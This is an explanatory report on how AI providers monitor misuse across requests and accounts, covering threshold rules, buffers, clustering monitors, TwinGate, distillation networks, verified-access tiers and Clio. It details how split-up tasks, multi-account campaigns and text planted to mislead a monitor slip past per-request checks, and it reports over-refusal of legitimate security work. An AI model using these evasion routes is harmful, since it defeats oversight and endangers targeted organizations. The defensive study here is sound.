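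This gives honest businesses a good reason to send identifiers, but OpenAI only recommends them, and the provider has to trust the customer to assign one per person. A session ID may change when a visitor returns, and someone who uses three products will normally have three unrelated identifiers. Hashing doesn't make users fully anonymous either. If a customer uses a plain hash of an email address, anyone who already has the address can hash it and look for a match.

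A provider can't always group requests into sessions. OpenAI monitors Astra for agents that act outside their user's instructions, but some API requests carry no persistent conversation identifier. The monitor can still send alerts about those requests, but it can't connect them into a complete session or pause the agent automatically.

### Rates, windows and buffers

Once a provider knows which requests belong together, it needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to flag an account. With a violation-rate threshold, it flags an account when violations make up too large a share of its requests. With a rolling window, it evaluates only the most recent requests together. With a buffer, it stores the most suspicious requests the account has ever sent and evaluates those together.

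An invented example shows the difference. A classifier scores each request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (clearly harmful), and three accounts send 12 requests each. The rules are:

- Rate: from the fifth request on, flag the account if at least 20% of its requests so far scored 0.8 or more.
- Window: flag the account if its last four scores average at least 0.5.
- Buffer: flag the account if its four highest scores so far average at least 0.5.

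| Account | Scores in order | Rate flags at | Window flags at | Buffer flags at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: openly harmful requests | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, then 0.1 seven times | Request 5 | Request 5 | Request 5 |
| B: split-up task, all at once | 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, then 0.1 six times | Never | Request 6 | Request 6 |
| C: split-up task, spread out | 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | Never | Never | Request 12 |

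The rate threshold misses B and C because none of their requests reaches 0.8. For B, the window average reaches 0.55 at the sixth request. C's four suspicious requests have the same scores as B's, but they are too far apart to all fit in the window, so its average never rises above 0.325. The buffer keeps all four and reaches 0.55 when the last one arrives.

How well a rate threshold works also depends heavily on request volume. A new customer with one false flag in five requests has a flag rate of 20%, while a large account can send 1,000 harmful requests among a million and stay at 0.1%.

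The buffer's longer memory also causes false alarms that the window doesn't produce. With the same size and limit, the buffer flags everything the window flags, including all the window's false alarms, because the four highest scores can't average less than the last four. It also adds its own. For example, an honest company that asks an occasional security question could produce exactly the same scores as account C.

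The risk of wrongly flagging an honest account grows as the account ages. If 1% of an honest account's requests score 0.5 or more, and the scores are independent, the chance that the account has sent at least four such requests is about 2% after 100 requests and 99% after 1,000. A provider can raise the threshold for busy accounts or give old scores less weight. Deletion rules also limit how long the buffer can keep data, just as they limit usage reports.

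A better solution is to have a language model read the requests in the buffer instead of averaging their scores. The model might detect that account C's four requests all concern the same hospital network, while the honest company's four are unrelated to each other.

### Tests of a buffer on split-up tasks

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a buffer of this kind in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025, since revised). The idea comes from image recognition, where monitors checked each image against a window of earlier ones, and Brown and colleagues applied it to individual users of language models. One of their motivating cases is a fraud in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used models at each stage, including for requests a monitor has no reason to flag, such as writing a cover letter.

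The researchers built a set of 50 biology questions and a smaller set of cybersecurity questions, choosing ones that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong. The harmful requests in their detection tests come from such questions. The harmless requests come from an existing test of potentially dangerous knowledge, and leading models almost always answer its questions. Because both groups cover similar subjects, they are harder to tell apart than abuse and ordinary traffic would be.

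| Monitor | What it judges | AUC on jailbreaks | AUC on split-up tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), as released | One request | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, retrained | One request | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3, retrained | Buffer of up to 30 requests | – | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | One request | – | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | Buffer of up to 30 requests | – | 0.86 |

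An AUC of 0.60 is slightly better than guessing. Retraining the guard helped a lot, but the researchers trained it on a fifth of the test's requests. A provider will rarely have training data that so closely matches the abuse it is about to face.

The retrained guard fills the buffer by scoring every request in a user's history of 10 to 400 requests and keeping the 30 with the highest scores. A second model reads those 30 from most to least suspicious and labels the user harmful or harmless. A harmful label blocks the user's later requests.

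Reading requests together helped the larger model far more than the smaller one, even though the larger model did worse than the retrained guard on single requests. Recognizing a pattern across 30 requests seems to take more general ability than judging a single request. Both models date from 2024, so a current model would probably gain more from the buffer.

The method also needs fairly little compute, because the second model has to run only when the buffer's contents change. If a user's scores arrive in random order, only about 107 of the first 400 requests change a 30-request buffer, whereas every request changes a rolling window.

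Its main weakness is that the guard's scores determine what enters the buffer. Brown and colleagues assume that harmful requests score higher, on average, than most of the same user's harmless ones. A decisive request that scores lower than 30 harmless ones does not reach the second model.

Harmless traffic also lowers precision. When one request in ten was harmful, judging each request on its own gave 15.6% precision at 90% recall, compared with 10% from flagging everything. Precision fell to 1.5% at one in 100 and 0.4% at one in 400. With the buffer, precision stayed between 13% and 19%, even when only one request in 4,000 was harmful.

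That stability may not mean much. The buffer figures apply to users and the others apparently to single requests, so they aren't directly comparable. If these tests also used histories of at most 400 requests, fewer than one in ten abusive users at the lowest level would have made any harmful request. A monitor could then reach 90% recall only by flagging nearly everyone, and its precision would mostly reflect the share of abusive users in the test. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that harmless traffic still causes many more false positives for every monitor they tried.

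The paper's tables also give "FPR" figures of 81% to 87% for the buffer, but these are one minus precision, not false-positive rates.

A buffer with an AUC of 0.86 could help a provider decide which accounts to examine next, but it would be a poor basis for automatic bans. It also relies on all of an abuser's requests carrying the same identifier. Someone with several accounts can get around that, although Brown and colleagues point out that new accounts cost money, take effort, and can attract attention themselves.

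### What happens when an account crosses a threshold

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts GPT-5 requests by risk, and an organization that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model. A week gives an honest business time to find the user responsible, but an agent can steal data in far less time.

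OpenAI has more options for responding to risky accounts with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to the system card, accounts that reach certain biology or cybersecurity thresholds may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for trusted access, remove advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. The company assesses cyber risk across whole operations and campaigns.

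An account's record can also change which requests the model refuses. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary for accounts OpenAI considers higher risk. This boundary excludes most security work that has both defensive and offensive uses. OpenAI's monitors also use more context when they check these accounts.

It is statistically sound to treat the same request differently depending on the account's record. Suppose an abusive account is 20 times as likely as an honest one to send a particular request. If the account had a 0.01% chance of being abusive before the request, that chance rises to 0.2%. If its record had already put the chance at 5%, it rises to 51%.

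The drawback is that mistakes compound. An honest tester who collects a few false flags may get the stricter boundary and then more refusals. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. It gave a similar warning before Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

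### Identity as evidence: Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's main reply to this complaint is Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that verifies security professionals and then relaxes some safeguards for them. OpenAI conceded in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) that its restrictions had caused friction for people working in good faith. Evidence about who is asking may distinguish a defender from an attacker when both send the same request.

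OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the program was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with extra tiers for people willing to verify more about themselves. Anthropic was more restrictive at the time, giving only about 40 organizations access to its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

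OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak. OpenAI's help page gave these tiers at the end of November 2026:

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Models with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Secure code review, patching, threat modeling | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Sorting vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response | Earlier models such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
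| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other enterprises | Advanced authorized security assessments, vulnerability research | The above, plus GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models and specialized Cyber models |

Approval for Red doesn't include GPT-6 Cyber, which needs a separate approval. Red approval takes effect only when an administrator enables Daybreak for particular projects or staff, so a company can keep the standard safeguards everywhere else.

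OpenAI's May announcement illustrates an earlier version of the tiers with the example of a user who asked for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. GPT-5.5 normally declined, but it wrote the demonstration if the user had trusted access. When the user asked it to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, and only the specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber complied.

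OpenAI also tested the effect on Astra. In figures from September, Astra completed 92% of exploit demonstrations with Daybreak Blue, up from 2.4% without it, and 76.9% of simulated-attack tasks, up from 7.4%. By late November, Blue members got fewer refusals on Astra only if their organization also had Red approval, so many verified defenders don't get this benefit on OpenAI's stronger models.

In May, OpenAI said that requests involving credential theft, stealth, persistence (keeping hidden access to a machine), malware deployment or attacks on third-party systems stay blocked for verified users. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks. Verified users also remain subject to monitoring and the usage policy.

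That continued monitoring is necessary because verification shows who applied for access, but not who is using the account today or whether the owner of a particular network has agreed to a test. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised accounts and trusted users who exceed their approved scope. A trusted account is also more valuable to a thief because the model refuses fewer of its requests. Since June, OpenAI has required individual members who use its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account security, while organizations can confirm that their own login system resists phishing.

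### The costs of verification

Applicants give up some privacy. According to OpenAI's help page from June, the company may ask about an organization's security capabilities, the work it plans to do and information that establishes trust. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, and in April OpenAI warned that its more permissive models may come with limits on uses it can't see. A security company's prompts may describe unpatched weaknesses in a client's systems, so letting OpenAI see them is a drawback.

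Individuals can't apply for Red and must be 18 or older to get Blue. OpenAI reviews each application, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. The company is also restricting access in places it considers high-risk. Approved organizations can't use Daybreak in products for their own customers. This is a problem for startups that sell security tools, although OpenAI points them to a separate partner program. The ban also helps with monitoring because it keeps the traffic with the fewest refusals away from accounts that hide thousands of end users.

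Verification can also make unverified accounts more suspect. Suppose 1,000 honest accounts and ten abusive ones do advanced security work, so about 1% are abusive. If 900 of the honest accounts join the program and none of the abusers do, abusers make up 9% of those left. A flag on an unverified account then becomes much stronger evidence of abuse, which helps the provider. But the 100 honest accounts that couldn't or wouldn't verify also come under more suspicion, though their behavior hasn't changed.

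## Linking related activity across accounts

A single account's record can't reveal a campaign divided among many accounts. Suppose a provider reviews any account that sends ten requests in a month with a harm score of 0.5 or more. A break-in that needs 40 such requests would trigger a review at the tenth if one account sent them all. If eight accounts share the work equally, each sends five and none reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold to five would catch this campaign, but it would also flag many more legitimate accounts, and a campaign spread over 20 accounts would still get through. A buffer of each account's most suspicious requests has the same weakness, because each buffer holds only part of the campaign.

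To combine evidence across accounts, the provider has to work out which ones belong together. Some links come from how the accounts operate, such as a shared payment card, a shared network address or coordinated request timing. Others come from content, such as near-identical prompts or a series of requests about the same company's servers.

Accounts can share infrastructure or send similar content for innocent reasons. Everyone in an office may share one network address, and 40 students doing the same security exercise will send nearly the same requests from 40 accounts. Shared infrastructure suggests that accounts have a common operator but doesn't reveal the operator's intent. Similar content suggests that users are working on the same subject, but they may not know each other.

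### Clustering requests as they arrive

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, link requests by content while the agents are still working. They first built a test attack in which one model receives a hacking task and gives pieces of it to agents in separate accounts. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of ten hard tasks alone, but solved about 37% when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that weren't given the goal. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught only about 20% of these attacks at modest false-positive rates, though it caught nearly all attacks that were split up within a single conversation.

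The new monitor handles each request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system computes an embedding of the same text.
3. The system compares this embedding with the center of every existing cluster, which is a group of similar requests from any account. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or opens a new one if none is near enough.
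4. The cluster stores the request and its score in a buffer, which drops duplicates and ranks entries by score.
5. If the evidence passes a threshold, a second monitor reads the new request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries and decides whether to refuse it. Otherwise the request goes through.

The formula for choosing the nearest cluster in step 3 is:

j* = arg max (eₜ · cⱼ), over clusters j = 1, …, Mₜ

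Here eₜ is the embedding of the new request, cⱼ is the center of cluster j, and Mₜ is the current number of clusters. The dot product measures similarity, and "arg max" picks the cluster with the highest similarity. If that similarity is below a limit, τ, the request becomes the center of a new cluster. For example, a request with similarities of 0.41, 0.78 and 0.63 to three clusters joins the second one if τ is 0.7, and starts a fourth if τ is 0.8.

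Reclustering all stored transcripts is far too slow to do for every request, though a provider might do it occasionally to study aggregate usage. With N transcripts and embeddings of d numbers each, comparing every pair takes on the order of d × N² operations, or about 10¹⁵ for a million transcripts and 1,000-number embeddings. Comparing only the new request with all the stored transcripts takes about a billion operations, and comparing it with 5,000 cluster centers takes about five million, plus a quick sort of the results.

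### How five moderate scores trigger a review

The second monitor runs when a new request scores high by itself, though not high enough for outright refusal, or when a cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious entries from different sessions. For the cluster condition, the system compares the sum of the cluster's k highest scores with a threshold set on separate data. It also requires k entries above a minimum score, so that one alarming request and a few harmless ones can't trigger a review this way.

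In this invented example, k is 5. The five scores must each be at least 0.4 and add up to at least 2.5, while a single request needs a score of 0.8 to get a review by itself. All five requests concern the same company's servers.

| Account | What the agent is asked to do | Score | Sum of the cluster's five highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | List the services running on a server | 0.45 | 0.45 |
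| B | Explain a configuration file from that server | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| C | Check which of a set of logins still work | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| D | Write a script that exports a customer database | 0.50 | 2.05 |
| E | Move a large archive to an outside address | 0.55 | 2.60 |

No account sends more than one suspicious request, and every score is well below 0.8. The fifth request raises the sum of the scores above 2.5, so the second monitor evaluates all five together. It may classify them as someone stealing the database or as a company's staff moving to a new hosting service. Even if it refuses the request from account E, the other four accounts will already have received their answers.

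The second monitor is instructed to decide first whether the evidence comes from one session or several, to give more weight to matching evidence from separate sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security exercises. In the tests, both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so any improvement came from reading related requests together. A provider could use a stronger model for the second monitor.

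### Tests in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues hid their attacks at random points in a stream of harmless conversations taken from public records of coding agents and web assistants. They sampled either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so a stream with 272 harmful conversations could contain 27,200 harmless ones. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new harmless traffic.

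A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaign recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
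| 100 | With clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering helps, but at a ratio of 100 to one the difference is only about five of the 50 tasks. The standard monitor also does much better here than its 20% in the first test, probably because the thresholds and counting methods differ.

At a ratio of 100 to one, clustering with a looser setting caught 85% of campaigns and refused at least one request in 4.3% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor disrupted 9% of harmless conversations to catch as many campaigns. Clustering also reduced the paper's measure of time to detection to 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. The measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so part of this roughly 30% improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns, and an intruder can still do a lot of damage in 25 steps.

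Response times stayed close to the standard monitor's for about 99% of requests. Only the rest had to wait for the second monitor.

The harmless traffic was also fairly easy to tell apart from the attacks, because most of it was ordinary programming, while the attack tasks came from hacking exercises, which the test's policy prohibited. A university security course would be a harder case, because its students' requests would fall into the same cluster from dozens of separate accounts.

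### Real traffic contains far less abuse

Even in the 100-to-one test, about 1% of conversations are harmful, probably a much higher share than a provider sees. Providers don't publish measured violation rates. The nearest available figure is Anthropic's estimate, quoted in Willison (2026), that a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 against using the model to develop competing models would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The estimate covers one safeguard, so it's only a rough guide to how common abuse is.

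If 300 of a million conversations (0.03%) were harmful, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would disrupt about 14,700 harmless ones. Even if the monitor refused something in all 300 harmful conversations, only about one disrupted conversation in 50 would be abusive. Brown and colleagues also report that the advantage of clustering narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. A provider could still use the clusters to choose what to investigate offline, where false alarms do less harm.

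Other research on linked accounts has the same problem. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test window, whereas 50 colluding accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%.

### Repeated jailbreak attempts

Six red-teamers who could see the monitor's scores and cluster assignments attacked it for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. Early versions of the monitor sometimes split one campaign between neighboring clusters, which delayed the review, and kept ambiguous entries so long that they caused false alarms. The final version can draw on several related clusters and shows the second monitor only the most suspicious entries.

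In red-teaming, Brown and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the monitor was good at catching ordinary jailbreaks. Attackers reuse variations of the same attempt even after they switch accounts, and their failed attempts stay in the cluster, which makes the next one easier to recognize. The more related material had built up in other sessions, the more often the monitor flagged a harmful request. Additional text within the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens.

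The monitor also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which red-teamers planted text to mislead the second monitor. These results have no matching false-positive rate, so they don't show how often the monitor would flag an honest user who keeps rephrasing a refused question.

### TwinGate

Ordinary embeddings group requests by subject, but the pieces of a harmful task may have little in common. A script that goes through every folder on a computer doesn't resemble a question about encryption, though both could help someone build ransomware. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to learn such connections. It uses no account information and treats all traffic as one anonymous stream.

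TwinGate has two encoders, which are models that produce embeddings. One is an existing model that represents the literal meaning of a request. The researchers trained the other to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together, by minimizing this penalty for each harmful request i:

Lᵢ = −(1 ÷ |P(i)|) × Σₚ log [exp(zᵢ · zₚ ÷ τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ ÷ τ)]

P(i) is the set of other requests in the training batch that serve the same goal, and the first sum runs over its members p. The second sum runs over every other request j in the batch, z is an embedding, and τ controls how sensitive the penalty is to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch contains one other request that serves the same goal and one harmless request. The penalty is about 0.002 if the similarities are 0.8 to the same-goal request and 0.2 to the harmless one, and about 6 if those values are swapped.

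Training pulls harmful requests into groups and pushes those groups away from harmless requests. It doesn't pull harmless requests together, since that could put unrelated ones in the same places as the attacks. A version that treated harmful and harmless requests alike did much worse. Training also included each harmful goal in its original, undivided form, which gave its pieces a common point to cluster around. The test did not include these undivided goals.

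When a request arrives, TwinGate makes two checks:

- If its literal meaning closely matches an earlier request, it gets the same verdict as that request. This keeps a popular harmless question from looking like a coordinated attack.
- Otherwise, TwinGate blocks the request if the second encoder places it very close to any earlier request.

The first piece of a task normally gets through because there is no earlier piece to match it with. In one test, TwinGate blocked attacks at request 2.65 on average. Requiring two earlier matches instead of one delayed the average block to request 3.40 and lowered recall from 77% to 73%.

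The full dataset has more than 3.6 million requests, including pieces of 8,681 harmful goals and about 250,000 harmless tasks. The same models split both kinds of task, so the encoder couldn't rely on differences in writing style. On goals it hadn't trained on, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of harmful tasks and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests had a false-positive rate nearly 100 times as high at the same recall. Attackers who knew how TwinGate worked succeeded in at most 18% of cases.

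TwinGate is also fast. On four GPUs with a million past requests in memory, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second and completed 99% of checks in less than 300 milliseconds. One GPU can store about six million past requests, roughly an hour of traffic at that rate. When memory fills up, the system merges similar entries. It worked nearly as well with space for only a quarter of the requests.

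These are good results, but the harmful goals come from publicly available safety tests, and the requests are standalone questions and instructions instead of agent sessions. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.2% per request would flag at least one request in about a third of harmless 200-request sessions.

Matching content also doesn't establish whether one person receives all the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a provider that can't link accounts cannot tell from request records alone who combines the answers. The paper suggests adding evidence or limits, such as reliable identity links, payment, reputation and rate limits, but all of these make access harder for honest customers too.

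### Networks that copy a model

Providers have published the most about linking accounts in cases of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude. Each exchange in a distillation campaign can be harmless on its own, because the violation comes from the purpose and scale of the whole collection.

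Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy coding agent could produce in a few sessions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives figures for later networks, some with even less traffic per account.

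| Company using the accounts | Accounts | Requests | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million in a day | About 860 |

A Moonshot account would hardly stand out by request volume alone. The content of its requests might not stand out either, because according to Anthropic, Moonshot was forwarding requests from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model.

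In other campaigns, the content of the prompts links the accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, suggest that someone is collecting training data.

Anthropic combines this with evidence about how the accounts operate. DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested one system was distributing the work among them. To identify the company behind a campaign, Anthropic used network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. Metadata from one campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's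 campaign with the company's public product plans, and detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

Linked accounts may serve more than one customer. Companies that distill Claude often buy access from proxy services, which resell it through large pools of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Proxy services also use stolen API keys, so a linked account may belong to a victim.

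### Expanding from a few flagged accounts

Older research on detecting model copying examined one account at a time and assumed that it contained the whole operation. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) instead compares a window of mixed traffic with harmless windows from the past. This can work when no account contains much of the campaign, but the provider still has to identify the responsible accounts. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, cites a content test that flagged only 12% to 31% of the colluding accounts, though 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluding.

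Khilar uses timing to find the rest. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending its next request from another account. The accounts take turns, so the number in use at any moment stays close to eight. With 40 independent customers, the number would vary much more. A ratio captures this difference:

R = Var(X₁ + … + X₄₀) ÷ (Var(X₁) + … + Var(X₄₀))

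The ratio R = Var(ΣXᵢ) / ΣVar(Xᵢ) is the variance of the total number of requests in progress divided by the sum of the accounts' individual variances. Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress at a given moment, and variance measures how much a quantity fluctuates. If each of 40 accounts has one request in progress 20% of the time and none otherwise, each account's variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the variances add up to 6.4. If the accounts are independent, the variance of the total is also about 6.4, so R is about 1. If the variance of the total is only 1, R is about 0.16. A value well below 1 suggests that the accounts share a program.

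Other timing statistics suit other ways of distributing requests. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, Khilar's method ranked the remaining members with AUCs of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for four kinds of group. The tests covered 742 accounts on a live system and up to 3,069 real accounts in records from a commercial AI service. Searching those records for artificially inserted groups failed when there were no flagged accounts to start from. Timing is therefore more useful for finding accounts linked to ones already flagged than for starting an investigation.

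One of the four groups imitated a legitimate company that spreads a queue of jobs over its own accounts, and its timing data looked exactly like a campaign's. Timing can link accounts, but the evidence of a violation has to come from the content, payment or identity records for which the accounts were first flagged.

*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026), which links separate agent sessions into campaigns, recommends sending strong matches to analysts instead of blocking them automatically. It also recommends comparing sessions only within the same customer organization, type of tool and time period, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of sessions. Ten thousand sessions make about 50 million pairs, but splitting them into 100 groups of 100 reduces that to 495,000. A provider looking for links between customers would have to group sessions by type of tool and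 time period alone.

### Bans and their side effects

Banning accounts one at a time does little to stop a large network. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace proxy accounts to a specific organization so it can act against the whole operation. It may also require identity checks when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail them. Because a network can spread its traffic over several services, Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers.

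Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that early evidence pointed to a drop of about 90% to 99% in the data that distillers obtain. This drop doesn't measure how many colluding accounts Anthropic finds. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, says the company also restricted access to Claude's written reasoning, the material that distillers want most. So a distiller whose accounts all escaped detection would still get less useful data.

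Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack. Khilar reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% alongside these bans, while 许 says that rate is for the classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The difference matters because wrongly banning one customer in 1,000 is much more serious than wrongly blocking one request in 1,000.

Distillation also leaves far more evidence than most campaigns. A network that sends millions of similar requests gives a provider many chances to link its accounts, whereas the database theft in the earlier example took five requests.

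The defenses cost Anthropic what it calls meaningful revenue, because distillers were paying for trillions of tokens. Some developers had to update their software to work with the new restrictions. Since September 24, Anthropic has resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, so the few honest customers whose requests are blocked by mistake are charged too.

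## Privacy-preserving analysis of aggregate usage

To find misuse that its classifiers weren't trained to detect, a provider can sort a large sample of conversations by subject and read a short description of each group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and uses it to study Claude usage without reading people's conversations. The company also runs a less private version to find abuse.

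Hierarchical summarization condenses one user's activity, while Clio groups conversations from many users to show what people are doing in general. Clio works on a stored sample, unlike monitors that cluster requests as they arrive.

### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. Analysts interested in one subject can first have a small model screen the sample with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a conversation relates to US politics. The rest of the process has seven steps:

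1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version, records attributes of each conversation, such as its language and how concerning it is on a scale from 1 to 5. An ordinary program counts the turns.
2. The same model summarizes the user's request in at most two sentences. Its prompt tells it to leave out names, locations and other private details but to be specific about anything harmful.
3. Clio computes a 768-number embedding of each summary, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into k clusters.
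4. Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, which helps it work out what sets the cluster apart.
6. A model audits each name and description for private information on a scale from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes anything that scores 1 or 2.
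7. The larger model arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a few broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

In step 3, k-means chooses k cluster centers, c₁ to cₖ, to minimize the total squared distance between each summary's embedding, eᵢ, and the nearest center:

minimize Σᵢ minⱼ ‖eᵢ − cⱼ‖²

Every summary goes to the cluster with the nearest center, even if it has little in common with anything there.

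Suppose a batch contains 10,000 conversations, k is 100, and a cluster needs at least 50 conversations from 25 accounts. These numbers and the conversations in the table are invented.

| Conversations | Typical summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 180 from 140 accounts, each asking for a five-star review of a named restaurant | Write a positive restaurant review in the voice of a regular customer | A cluster called "Write positive restaurant reviews as a customer" |
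| 60 from two accounts at a small company, about its unreleased product | Draft marketing plans for a new kitchen appliance | Clio drops the cluster because it has too few accounts |
| Three from one account, about breaking into a hospital's network | Find weaknesses in a medical organization's network | The summaries join 147 others in "Troubleshoot computer networks" |

Step 2 removes the restaurants' names. The reviews might end up under "Create marketing content" in the hierarchy. An analyst who finds 180 requests for reviews by supposed regulars may suspect fraud, though some could come from real customers who wanted help with the wording. The hospital break-in doesn't appear in the results.

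### Accuracy, privacy and cost

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations covering 20 known subjects in 15 languages. It assigned 94% to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%, partly because the models were evasive about such material. In both tests, the researchers gave Clio the list of broad subjects and had it sort its clusters into them, so the figures don't measure how well it discovers subjects by itself.

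Human reviewers also checked the individual steps, rating 96% of 200 summaries of real conversations accurate and finding that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there.

To test privacy, the researchers ran the automated auditor on a sample of 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the original conversations and 1.5% of the summaries, and it rated every final cluster description 4 or 5. The auditor had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but many of those contained obvious identifiers such as names and addresses, which are easier to recognize than a combination of ordinary facts that identifies someone.

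Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. The first two steps accounted for $45 of that. Reading 100,000 agent sessions of 204,000 tokens each would cost about $5,100.

Anthropic has since tested Clio with outside researchers. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) reported in August, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. They received only the aggregated results.

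In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic cautions those teams that the 2024 accuracy figures apply to what conversations are about, and that it never validated accuracy for judgments about behavior or emotions. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters.

Clio's descriptions tend to exaggerate harm because the prompts encourage the model to name it. Ordinary legal guidance, for example, may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore recommends against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. For abuse detection, an alarming cluster name is still a reason to look further.

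### Finding coordinated abuse

A group of conversations can reveal abuse that no single conversation does. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that in late September 2024 the company found a network of automated accounts using Claude to generate spam for search engines. The Clio system had grouped many requests from different accounts for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations violated the usage policy individually, but the coordination did, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

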